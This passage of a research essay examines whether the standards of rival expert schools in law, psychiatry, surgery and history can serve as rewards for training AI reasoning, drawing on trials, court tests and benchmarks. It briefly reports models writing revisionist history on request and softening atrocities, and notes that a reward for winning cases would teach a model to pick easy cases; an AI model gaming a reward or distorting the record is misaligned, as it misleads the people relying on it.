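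Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalizations. Their study used one small model and one editing method, and a capable language model judging from a rubric may make better use of written criteria. A textualist's rules are also easier to state than a sense of what will sell. Still, a developer should test a school's rubric against its members' actual scores before using it as a reward.

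Descriptions based on behaviour may work better. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial to estimate how much weight the Court gave to features such as delay or access to a lawyer. They relied on the Court's decisions rather than its own account of its method. They also estimated the weights used by ten language models and compared each model's with the Court's on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. When Weller and Barkett told each model which features the Court weighted heavily, eight moved closer to the Court, and the lowest score rose to about 0.70. But the same approach barely helped with a bank's past decisions on consumer credit.

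Experts change their minds, which also limits how well any reward model can match them. Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% went up by a point and 25% went down by one. These figures are all exact eighths, so there may have been very few proposals.

Small schools would have the least data. The Jafari study had only one psychiatrist for each framework, so a reward model trained on the scores of C, the culturally minded psychiatrist, would learn C's own habits along with any standards that culturally minded psychiatrists share. Shared components would reduce the number of judgments needed from each expert, but it would still take several experts to show what a school's members have in common.

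### Who picks the school?

The psychiatry researchers still recommend modelling the three frameworks separately. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), they want developers to use each framework where it fits best, disclose which ones they used in testing, and treat disagreement as a sign that a person should look at the case.

Keeping the schools separate is better than averaging three incompatible standards, but the schools also disagree about when each framework is appropriate. When someone mentions suicide, Psychiatrist A would put safety first, while Psychiatrist B would object that a cold, cautious answer could make that person close the chat. A developer who sends every such conversation to the safety-first model has sided with A.

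The user could choose the school instead. That suits a lawyer, who may reasonably want the best purposivist argument for one client and the best textualist argument for the next. It suits a judge less well, since a judge who picks a method after seeing which result it gives isn't following a method. Most patients and tenants have never heard of the schools and couldn't make an informed choice. Halpern and colleagues also warn that extreme personalization can reinforce biases and create echo chambers. A hospital or court could set one standard for everyone who works there, which would at least make someone accountable for the choice.

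Users may not be able to tell which standard a model has applied. Weller and Barkett gave five models the same 600 credit applications. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68.0%, yet their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. This difference is obvious across 600 decisions, but an applicant who sees only one decision can't detect it.

A written trace helps because a reader can see whether it relies on a rule's words or its aim, but the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. A label naming the school is also unreliable unless someone checks it against the model's behaviour. One check is to ask the same questions under each label, including some where the schools should agree and some where they should differ. If a "textualist" model and a "purposivist" model both admit the ambulance for the same reasons, at least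 one of the labels is wrong.

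## Can the choice rest on something firmer than a vote?

Whoever picks the school needs a reason, and often isn't an expert in the field. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree on a question the layperson can't judge directly. A developer choosing between a textualist and a purposivist rubric is in much the same position, though with more time and money than most laypeople.

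### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five things a layperson can look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, appraisals by people who assess experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their past record.

A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, but warns that a well-coached witness can also sound quick and well informed. Comparing their replies will seldom help a developer choose between established schools. Textualists and purposivists, for example, have had decades to prepare their replies, and a language model can write a fluent rebuttal for either side.

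Counting the experts on each side is more tempting, and Goldman analyses it with probabilities. Let $H$ be the disputed claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts each accepting it. The strength of their combined evidence is

$$\frac{P(X,Y \mid H)}{P(X,Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is how much more likely the first expert is to accept $H$ if it is true than if it is false. The second fraction is the same ratio for the second expert, given that the first has accepted $H$. Suppose each expert is right two times in three and $H$ starts with a probability of 50%. If the first expert accepts $H$, its probability rises to 67%. If the second expert also accepts it after judging independently, the second fraction is also 2 and the probability rises to 80%. If the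 second expert is just as likely to follow the first when $H$ is false as when it is true, the second fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 67%.

Ten experts who all follow one leader therefore count as one. Three independent experts on the other side would outweigh them and lower the probability of $H$ to 20%.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general. One reason to agree with him is that people choose whom to follow. A lawyer who studied both theories before becoming a textualist provides some evidence for textualism, but one who learned it from the only professor available provides almost none. This holds even if the first lawyer now accepts whatever leading textualists say. A developer who has only a list of names and votes can't tell these lawyers apart.

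Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, because an authority certifies people who have mastered the methods it considers fundamental. A Japanese qualification in pathology is good evidence that someone can apply Japanese criteria for cancer, but not that those criteria are better than Western ones.

Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But both sides of a dispute may have something to gain. Montini and Graham (2015), in *Entrenched practices and other biases*, describe such a case in American breast surgery. Surgeons earned more from removing the breast, while hospitals and radiotherapists earned more from a smaller operation followed by radiation.

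Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. Some claims that a layperson can't assess now will be easy to check later. Goldman's example is the prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Few people today could work out whether it is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know things other people don't, and a layperson can see this without understanding the method.

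Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that using any of these five kinds of evidence well takes expertise. To discount followers, for example, one has to know how much deference is normal in a field, and good scientists routinely rely on each other's work. Levy thinks people mostly use such evidence to extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones. A developer who asked textualist professors to name the best judges would probably get a list of textualists.

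This objection has less force against records, because a developer, unlike a juror, can commission a test and wait for the results. But Levy points out that in lasting disputes the experts often disagree about what counts as success. Economists accused epidemiologists of judging COVID lockdowns by the deaths prevented and ignoring the lockdowns' indirect harm to health. A record can settle a dispute between schools only if both accept the same measure of success.

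### A dispute between surgeons that trials could settle

For much of the twentieth century, the standard treatment for breast cancer was the radical mastectomy, which the American surgeon William Halsted described in 1894. It removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. According to *Breast Cancer Surgery*, a review of the field, the operation relied on the theory that cancer spreads outward in an orderly way through neighbouring lymph channels. If so, removing more tissue should save more lives. In the 1970s another American surgeon, Bernard Fisher, argued that the disease has often spread through the body before anyone finds it, so more extensive surgery would not necessarily prevent distant tumours.

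The two sides could interpret the same death differently. Montini and Graham report that when radical surgery failed, its supporters blamed the operation for coming too late or removing too little. By that reasoning, a patient's death could never count against the theory.

Randomized trials avoided this problem by comparing groups of patients instead of explaining individual deaths. In 1971, Fisher's research group, the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project, began a trial comparing radical mastectomy with total mastectomy, which removes the breast but leaves the chest muscles. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial* (2002) gives the final results. A second trial, begun in 1976, compared total mastectomy with lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and some tissue around it. *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial* (2002) gives its results.

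The table gives the hazard ratio for death, which compares the death rates in two groups. A ratio of 1 means the rates were the same, and a ratio above 1 means women died at a higher rate after the smaller operation.

| Trial | Smaller operation | Larger operation | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, no sign of cancer in the nodes | Total mastectomy | Radical mastectomy | 1.03 (0.87 to 1.23) |
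| 1971, no sign of cancer in the nodes | Total mastectomy and radiation | Radical mastectomy | 1.08 (0.91 to 1.28) |
| 1971, signs of cancer in the nodes | Total mastectomy and radiation | Radical mastectomy | 1.06 (0.89 to 1.27) |
| 1976 | Lumpectomy | Total mastectomy | 1.05 (0.90 to 1.23) |
| 1976 | Lumpectomy and radiation | Total mastectomy | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) |

The first trial included 1,665 women and the second 1,851. None of the differences was statistically significant, but in the first trial the researchers could not rule out a difference of a few percentage points.

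The 1971 trial also tested Halsted's theory. *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* reports that when surgeons removed nodes that had seemed healthy, they found cancer in the nodes of about 40% of the women. Because the researchers assigned treatments at random, roughly the same share of the women who kept their nodes must have had hidden cancer there. Fewer than half that number later developed visible disease in the armpit, and survival was about the same in both groups.

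Neither American trial compared radical mastectomy with lumpectomy directly. A trial in Milan came closer. It compared radical mastectomy with removal of a quarter of the breast followed by radiation, in 701 women with small tumours. After about 20 years, 41.2% of the women in the radical mastectomy group had died, compared with 41.7% in the other group, according to *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized study* (2002).

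These results are much firmer than a vote, which at first would have contradicted them. Montini and Graham report that the number of radical mastectomies in the United States rose every year until 1968. A rubric based on the majority view of American surgeons at that time would have penalized a model for recommending the smaller operation. *Breast conservation, mastectomy and axillary surgery in New South Wales women* recounts that by 1990 a conference of the US National Institutes of Health preferred conserving the breast for most women with early cancer. Montini and Graham argue that the trials alone were not enough to end radical mastectomy, and that patients' refusals, earlier detection and the availability of radiotherapy also helped.

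The random assignment was essential. *Effectiveness Without Efficacy* describes later studies of ordinary cancer records, one covering 132,149 patients, in which women who kept the breast lived longer than those who had a mastectomy. The randomised trials found no such advantage. The two groups in the records may have differed in health or income before surgery. A developer who built an outcome reward from hospital records could therefore favour a school because its patients were healthier to begin with.

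The trials turned one disputed step into a factual one for a process reward. Graders from any school should now give a low score to a trace containing the claim "removing the chest muscles will help her live longer." The trials didn't settle every step, however. In Milan, cancer came back in the same breast in 8.8% of the women who had the smaller operation, while 2.3% of the radical group had a local recurrence. How much that difference matters compared with losing a breast depends on the patient, and two doctors who accept all the figures could still advise her differently.

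Trials might also settle part of the dispute among the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies. Psychiatrist B believed that cold, generic replies make people close the chat. Researchers could assign warmer or more cautious replies at random, with proper safeguards, and count how many people went on to seek help. If Psychiatrist C wants disclaimers because C believes they make people safer, the same trial could test that. But if C thinks people have a right to know they are talking to an AI, the trial's results would not count against the disclaimer.

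### Why winning in court is not the same test

A lawyer's record is a poor guide to the quality of legal work, although it seems to offer a similar measure because every case has a winner. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *JudgmentBench* that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge has other preferences, and a weak one can win because the law is clearly on its side. A reward based on winning would partly teach a model to choose easy cases.

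Testing which theory of interpretation better predicts court decisions would amount to another vote, taken among fewer people, because it would show which school had more judges. Suppose 100 disputed cases go to a court whose textualist majority follows its theory faithfully. A textualist model would predict nearly all the results. After a few retirements, a purposivist model might do just as well on the next 100 cases.

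Even in a proper experiment, it would be hard to decide what to measure. Many courts already assign judges to cases at random, so a researcher could compare what happens after textualist and purposivist judges rule. But a textualist might measure how well people could predict the ruling from the words of the law, and a purposivist might measure how far the ruling advanced the law's purpose. Surgeons on both sides cared whether their patients survived, whereas the two schools of judges have no comparable measure that both would accept as decisive.

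Some of the rival schools' narrower claims are testable. A survey can show whether ordinary readers think "no vehicles in the park" covers an ambulance, and a textualist who is wrong about that should lose marks. But the result wouldn't settle whether the ordinary reading should decide the case.

History offers even less, because nobody can repeat an event under different conditions. New evidence sometimes settles a fact. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and spread radiation across the Urals. Officials said nothing or described a small industrial accident, and later disclosures showed that critics of the official account had been right. But the dispute between Browning and Goldhagen is largely about what testimony proves. More interrogation records would give both historians more to interpret, but wouldn't show which of them interprets it better.

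### How courts treat rival schools of medicine

Judges have long had to deal with experts who follow different methods. When a patient sues a doctor, each side may call respected specialists who disagree about the treatment, and a judge or jury without medical training has to decide. English and American courts have developed tests for when a doctor may rely on a school that other doctors reject.

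The English test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant. Some doctors used relaxants, and others avoided them because the drugs carried their own risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent for using a method that "a responsible body of medical men" with the same skill considers proper, even if another body of doctors would have done something else.

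Forty years later, the House of Lords added a condition in *Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority*. A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties had died after a doctor failed to come. The doctor said that she would not have put a tube into his windpipe even if she had come, and another doctor gave evidence supporting that decision. The Lords held that such support is not always enough. As isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* quotes the judgment, the court must be satisfied that the body of opinion is "reasonable or responsible". The experts who hold it must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a logical conclusion. The Lords expected judges to reject an expert opinion on this ground only rarely, and they found for the hospital.

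Pennsylvania law also considers how many experts support a treatment. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a surgeon had used a tourniquet during leg surgery on a patient who later had nerve damage, and experts disagreed about whether its use was acceptable. Earlier Pennsylvania decisions had been inconsistent about whether a second school of thought needed many followers or only respected ones. The state's Supreme Court required both. A doctor may follow a treatment that a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals advocate, even if they are a minority. The court set no minimum number, and it required the doctor to prove that the second school exists.

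A developer could use any of these tests to decide which schools get a rubric. The table applies them to breast surgery at two dates. Its verdicts are informed guesses because no court has ruled on a rubric.

| Test | Would it admit smaller operations in 1965? | Would it admit routine radical mastectomy today? |
|---|---|---|
| *Bolam*: a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice | Probably, since a few reputable surgeons used them | Possibly, if a group of qualified surgeons still defended it |
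| *Bolitho*: the doctors' reasons must also be logical | Probably, since early reports were favourable | Probably not, because it does more damage and the trials found no benefit in survival |
| *Jones*: a considerable number of respected doctors advocate it | Perhaps not in the United States, where few surgeons did | No, because few surgeons would advocate it |

The Pennsylvania test might have excluded the school that turned out to be right. *Bolam* alone has the opposite weakness, since it accepts any group of qualified people, however bad their reasons. *Bolitho* suits a rubric best because it depends on reasons, not on how many experts hold a view. Levy's objection still applies to it, though, since somebody has to judge the logic of a field they may not know. The Lords dealt with this by setting a low bar, and a developer could do the same.

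Textualism and purposivism would easily pass all three tests, so the tests can't help a developer choose between them. This is expected, since the courts designed the tests to decide which doctors to leave unpunished, not to find the best treatment. The natural equivalent for a reward is to write a separate rubric for each school that passes and none for the schools that fail.

### When a rival account is a distortion

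Some accounts look like the work of a school but exist to mislead. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset for testing how language models handle them. It covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions. Each event has a factual account, based on mainstream scholarship, and a revisionist one that a government or ideological movement has promoted. For the Kyshtym explosion, the revisionist account is the official Soviet story.

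The researchers asked five language models about every event in 11 formats, including a museum label, a fact check and a set of debate arguments. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each response was closer to the factual account. When the question was neutral, 10.6% to 31.6% of responses were not closer to the factual account. When the question asked for the revisionist version, this share rose to 80.7% to 96.9%.

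The pairs work well for an event like Kyshtym, but less well when part of the disagreement is legitimate. Historians agree that millions of people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33 and that government policy was a major cause. They disagree about whether Stalin's government intended to destroy Ukrainians as a people. A response that blames the famine on bad harvests alone distorts the record, while one that says historians dispute the intent reports it correctly. If the factual account in a pair called the famine a deliberate genocide, a judge comparing responses with that account could mark down both responses.

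The scoring makes this problem worse. Responses that fail the first check are scored from 1 (fully revisionist) to 4 (mostly factual). A 3 means "false balance", which includes presenting both accounts without saying which is correct. That is a fair criticism when one account is the official Soviet story about Kyshtym, but an Overton-pluralist model is supposed to present both accounts in a real dispute between schools. Of the Grok-3-mini responses that failed the first check, 44.7% got a 3. Those could include both timid answers about settled facts and good answers about open questions, which the score does not separate.

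Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the accounts from scholarly and archival sources without the direct involvement of professional historians, and that some labels may be contested. To check the models' judging, they had five people label 30 responses. The models' majority verdict agreed with the people's majority more closely than the people agreed with each other. This suggests that the models can apply the labels about as well as people can, but it doesn't test whether the labels are right.

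How an account treats evidence is a better guide than whether it is called "revisionist". In Irish history, for example, academic historians who questioned the nationalist account of the past are usually called revisionists too. Soviet officials hid what had happened at Kyshtym and dismissed reports of radiation as rumours or foreign lies. Browning and Goldhagen both cited their evidence, debated each other in public and tried to explain the testimony that did not fit their accounts. A developer could require the same of any school before writing a rubric for it, much as *Bolitho* requires doctors to have considered the risks. Historians would still have to judge whether a particular account meets the requirement.

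### Can comparisons avoid the choice?

If the trouble lies in writing criteria, perhaps experts should skip them and just say which of two answers is better. *JudgmentBench* provides some evidence for this. The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 realistic tasks from legal practice, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. Then 51 practising lawyers, with 3 to 35 years' experience, assessed the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers using a rubric written by legal experts or compared the same kind of answers in pairs.

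Yang and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse. Comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubrics 0.150. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubrics.

The gap between single judgments was much smaller. A lawyer comparing two answers preferred the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores put them in the right order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. With about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels in each task, a modest advantage was enough to produce a nearly perfect order. The rubrics' weakness may also have been partly specific to the ones used here. When answers from different levels were compared on a single criterion, they got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time, so most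 criteria did little to separate them.

Length explains some of the lawyers' success. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which they had reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better answers. The estimate assumes that length helps and hurts equally, and longer legal answers may be better if they cover more exceptions.

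None of this shows that comparisons are neutral between schools, because the experiment included no rival schools. Claude's instructions defined quality in advance by six features, such as analytical depth and completeness, and even these are not entirely neutral. "Precision" meant engaging with exact wording, which a textualist would value more than a purposivist. "Judgment" meant a willingness to take positions, which counts against an answer that explains both readings and leaves the choice to the user.

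When schools differ, experts comparing two traces still judge by their own school's standard, but their choices don't show what that standard is. Suppose six textualists and four purposivists compare the two ambulance traces. The textualist trace wins 60% of the comparisons, so the usual formula for turning comparisons into rewards gives it a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher than the other trace's. With four textualists and six purposivists, its reward would be 0.41 lower. Someone who objected to a rubric could point to the criterion about the law's aim and argue about its weight, but the comparisons record only which trace won.

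Comparisons are still a good way to collect judgments within a school. If a developer recorded which theory each lawyer held, textualists could compare textualist traces and purposivists could compare purposivist ones. The lawyers could then reward skill that is hard to spell out in criteria, without voting on which theory is right.

### A proof checker for law

A computer can check a mathematical proof regardless of who wrote it. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose something similar for law. A language model would translate a statute into a formal language, and a small separate program would check the result. The model would get full marks for a well-formed translation that passes a set of tests, partial credit for a well-formed one that fails some of them, and nothing for a malformed one.

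This should work best for rules that leave little to interpret. Suppose a deadline under German law is one month from an event on 31 January 2027. February has no 31st, so the period ends on the month's last day, 28 February. That is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 1 March. A lawyer of any school would accept this calculation, and mistakes in such calculations have serious consequences.

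For less definite questions, Heydari and Leowald promise only to check the structure of the argument. One example is the five-factor American test for whether an activity affects trade between states enough for Congress to regulate it. The factors include whether the activity is economic. The checker could confirm that an argument addresses all five factors in the right order and that the conclusion follows, but the language model would still decide whether growing a plant at home is an economic activity.

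Someone must therefore choose a reading of the rule before the checker can be used. As with the syllogism, textualists could translate the park rule as barring every vehicle, and purposivists could translate it as barring only vehicles that endanger people. Both translations would be well formed, and the checker would certify the result of either.

The tests could also favor one school. Heydari and Leowald would take them from legal commentary and worked examples. If the standard commentary said that ambulances may enter, the textualist translation would fail and the model would learn the purposivist one. The program's result would then depend on who wrote the commentary, even though it would look as objective as a proof.

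Heydari and Leowald reply that precedent gradually settles open questions. They draw on the philosopher John Horty's account of precedents as rankings of reasons. If a court bans a moped from the park because its dangerous speed matters more than its use for recreation, a later court must also ban a motorized scooter when the same reasons apply. But they acknowledge that this ranking would not decide whether to ban an ambulance, because the earlier court never weighed an emergency. Courts also change their minds. In another example from Heydari and Leowald, an appeals court treated an earlier ruling as settling that a dredge was not a vessel, and the US Supreme Court then held that it was. A checker that relied on the earlier ruling would have certified the wrong answer.

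The proposal is also untested. Heydari and Leowald have not compared it with other legal AI systems. They cite an experiment in which a language model translated French tax law into a formal language, and 88.8% of the results had valid syntax. That is encouraging, but a program with valid syntax can still express the wrong rule.

### Rewarding only what every school demands

The remaining option is to score reasoning traces only on the standards that all the schools share. Lawyers of every school expect a trace to quote the rule accurately, cite cases that exist and reach a conclusion that follows from its premises. Historians expect one another to report documents correctly. A developer would not need to count votes, because each discipline requires these standards of everyone.

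Under a strict standard of inference, traces from both schools would have to state the premise that divides them. The original ambulance trace lets the ambulance in because that serves the rule's aim. That conclusion doesn't strictly follow without another premise, such as "a rule does not apply where applying it would defeat its aim". A textualist trace needs a premise too, such as "a rule applies to everything its words cover".

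The table applies two shared criteria, with equal weight, to four invented traces. The first two state their premises in this way.

| Trace | Quotes the rule accurately? | Conclusion follows, with no contradiction? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textualist: the ambulance must stay out | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| Purposivist: the ambulance may enter | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| Says that only the words count, then relies on the aim | Yes | No | 0.5 |
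| Misquotes the rule as "no dangerous vehicles" and lets the ambulance in | No | Yes | 0.5 |

This reward penalizes reasoning that mixes schools incoherently, which could earn full marks when the school most favourable to each step scored it. A formal checker could do part of the scoring, and people from any school could check the rest.

A reward based on shared standards doesn't score whether the premise that divides the schools is right. In the case of the church that hired an English minister, it could score claims about the records of Congress but not the step from what Congress wanted to what the law covers. A judge ruling on the case needs to know whether that step is valid, and training on shared standards would not help the model answer that question.

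A trace can also mislead by omission even if its quotations are accurate. In HistoricalMisinfo, the most common fault in several models' failed responses was leaving out or softening the worst facts. GPT-4.1-mini did this in 54.5% of its failed responses. A museum label can describe a massacre as "population displacement" without misquoting anyone. A developer could add a criterion against omitting important evidence, but the schools disagree about which evidence is important. A purposivist would criticize a trace that ignored the records of Congress, while a strict textualist would see no reason to mention them.

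Even the standard of inference can favour one way of reasoning. Lawyers who argue by analogy and historians who explain people's actions seldom deduce their conclusions. If the reward required strict deduction, both Browning and Goldhagen would fail. If it required only that the evidence make the conclusion likely, a judge would have to decide how likely it is that a policeman who feared looking weak killed without hatred, which is what the two historians disagree about.

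## Does rewarding one school entrench it?

Rewarding a school entrenches it if it gains or keeps dominance because developers trained AI systems on its standards, rather than because its reasoning is better. No study has followed this process from beginning to end. The fear that it will happen assumes five steps, each leading to the next. The table illustrates them with a hypothetical legal model trained on a textualist rubric.

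| Link | In the example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours a school | Textualist traces score higher than purposivist ones | Follows from the arithmetic of scoring |
| The model adopts the school's method | The model relies on ordinary meaning even in cases unlike its training cases | Experiments show that models lean toward certain methods, but not that a reward caused the leaning |
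| Users take the method up | Judges and lawyers who use the model start to argue like textualists | Surveys show that judges use AI, but not that it changes their method |
| Users' work becomes training text and expert labels | The next model learns from briefs and scores that the first one influenced | Experiments on other kinds of writing give partial support |
| Rival schools lose students and data | Fewer people learn purposivism, so fewer can score purposivist traces | Conjecture, supported by analogies from science |

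### Models that act like formalists

In *Judge AI*, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy when deciding the war-crimes appeal, as the law students had. Posner and Saran call it a formalist, meaning it applies legal rules to the facts and leaves out considerations such as fairness. Formalism is broader than textualism, since a formalist can follow precedents as strictly as statutes.

Prompting did not change this. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they also told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

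Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used the car-accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges, who had to decide which state's law applied. Some judges had to use an older rule, which picks the state where the accident happened. Others had to use a modern standard, which picks the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. GPT-5 reportedly reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed between two states.

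Klerman and Spamann noted that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to decide by the older rule. These judges got the law wrong by being more mechanical than it required, so not all of the judges' errors came from soft-heartedness.

Other models behave similarly. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less formalist, so prompting may be more useful than *Judge AI* suggests.

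A model that changes its whole method on request hasn't adopted a school the way a committed textualist has. But most users don't ask for a method, so they get the model's default.

### Where does the leaning come from?

Neither of Posner and Saran's studies shows that reward training made the models formalist. Both tested finished models, so they can't separate the effect of reward from the rest of the training. Posner's own explanation is the text that models learn from. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that AI learns the "official story" of law, the formal reasons that judges publish. This fits the experiment with human judges, whose written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character. A model that learned only from such reasons could become formalist without reward training.

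The post on *Judge AI* suggests instead that formalism is embedded in the model's architecture. The experiment doesn't support this, since it did not compare architectures. The claim may not reflect the researchers' considered view, because Claude wrote the post and they edited it lightly.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), criticizes judges who treat chatbots as a way to look up American usage. Ho says this ignores how developers train and tune the models to give certain kinds of answer. Tuning probably does matter, but we can't tell from this remark whether it makes models more formalist.

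Differences between models offer another clue. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked several models for advice on "efficient breach", breaking a contract because paying compensation costs less than keeping it. One school of contract law treats a contract as a promise that it is wrong to break, while another treats it as an option to perform or pay. Given identical cases, one model recommended breach 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time. On average, the models recommended breach 8.9 percentage points more often when the contract fixed the compensation in advance.

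If the models all learned from much the same public text, a gap this wide suggests that developers' later choices matter, though the training texts may have differed. The result is evidence against the idea that AI is already pushing lawyers toward a single school. Rizner and Krzus conclude that a court or firm choosing a model is also choosing a philosophy of contract. Rizner works on AI products at the legal technology company Filevine and has a commercial interest in the question, but the size of the gap makes the conclusion hard to avoid.

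None of the studies described here ran a direct test, which would train one copy of a model on a textualist rubric and another on a purposivist rubric. Researchers would then give both copies and the original model legal questions unlike any in the training. If the two copies' answers diverged, the reward would be the cause.

### Steady reasons, unsteady answers

A model can't spread a method that it applies differently each time. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently models answer questions about ordinary meaning, the textualist's central concern. They used 138 disputes based on real insurance contracts. In one, a driver's policy covers car accessories, and an accident damages the driver's GPS device. The model must say whether the policy covers the loss, based on how ordinary speakers understand "accessory".

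The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or by asking whether the model agreed that the driver was *not* covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 pairs of model and dispute produced the same verdict all nine times, when tossing a coin for each answer would have produced about eight.

This is less serious than it looks for GPT-4, the strongest model in the study. It gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes (91%). Coin tosses would agree that often in only 18% of disputes. Many of the other models were small, and six of the 15 gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question in at least 127 disputes. The negative versions also test whether a model can handle "not", which is a different skill from knowing what an accessory is. None of the 15 was a reasoning model, which works through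 a problem at length before answering. Still, a judge who asked GPT-4 only once could easily have got a verdict that a slight rewording would reverse.

A later comparison is more favorable to chatbots. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that Duke University researchers compared chatbots' judgments of what a reasonable person would think or do with people's judgments. The chatbots' judgments were close to people's overall but showed some worrying trends.

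Legal arguments can also change a model's answer. Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the constitutional questions from two US Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action. The two models largely agreed with each other, but their answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers raised counterarguments that any first-year law student could have thought of, both models reversed themselves every time.

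This need not contradict *Judge AI*, in which GPT-4o did not change its decisions. Posner and Saran tried to sway it with sympathy, while Coan and Surden used legal arguments, and a formalist should respond only to legal arguments. So a model could be consistent about which kinds of reasons count and still be unreliable in the conclusions it draws from them. If AI does entrench something in law, it may be a style of argument more than a set of results.

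### Learning a belief from its symptoms

The best evidence that narrow training can instil something as general as a method comes from research on beliefs about the self. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a single belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, remembers them and explains them.

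The researchers took ten models and trained separate versions of each on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Every reaction in a set came from the same belief, but very few named it. They then gave each version a questionnaire with six replies to every item, one for each of six beliefs. They looked at kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as what the speaker would remember or do next. Before training, the models chose a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as chance would predict. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time.

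The training also changed how the models answered factual questions. Versions trained on the belief that they were incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as versions trained on the opposite belief, even on questions that both could answer correctly. The training data did not target this behavior.

If professional methods spread in the same way, a model trained on textualist traces about park rules and insurance might learn the principle that only the words count. It might then apply that principle to wills, treaties or hospital guidelines, even if the developer thought the rubric covered only one narrow task.

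This comparison is limited because Wu and colleagues trained the models to imitate examples rather than rewarding them, and because a belief about oneself is different from a rule about evidence. The effect was also partial. The models still chose other beliefs on most items, and the effect shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size when the researchers changed the model's role.

Replacing some of the training reactions with reactions from a second belief weakened the first belief more than replacing them with neutral reactions did. A developer who trains a model on a mix of textualist and purposivist traces might likewise leave both schools less entrenched.

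### What judges use AI for

Judges have begun to use these systems. Althouse (2026), a law blogger, quotes a Washington Post report that more than 60% of judges in a survey had used AI in their work. Althouse asks what the survey counted as use and points out that the figure covers only judges who admitted it. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI to put the events of a case in order, a task that used to take law clerks up to an hour. Using AI this way probably does little to spread a theory of interpretation.

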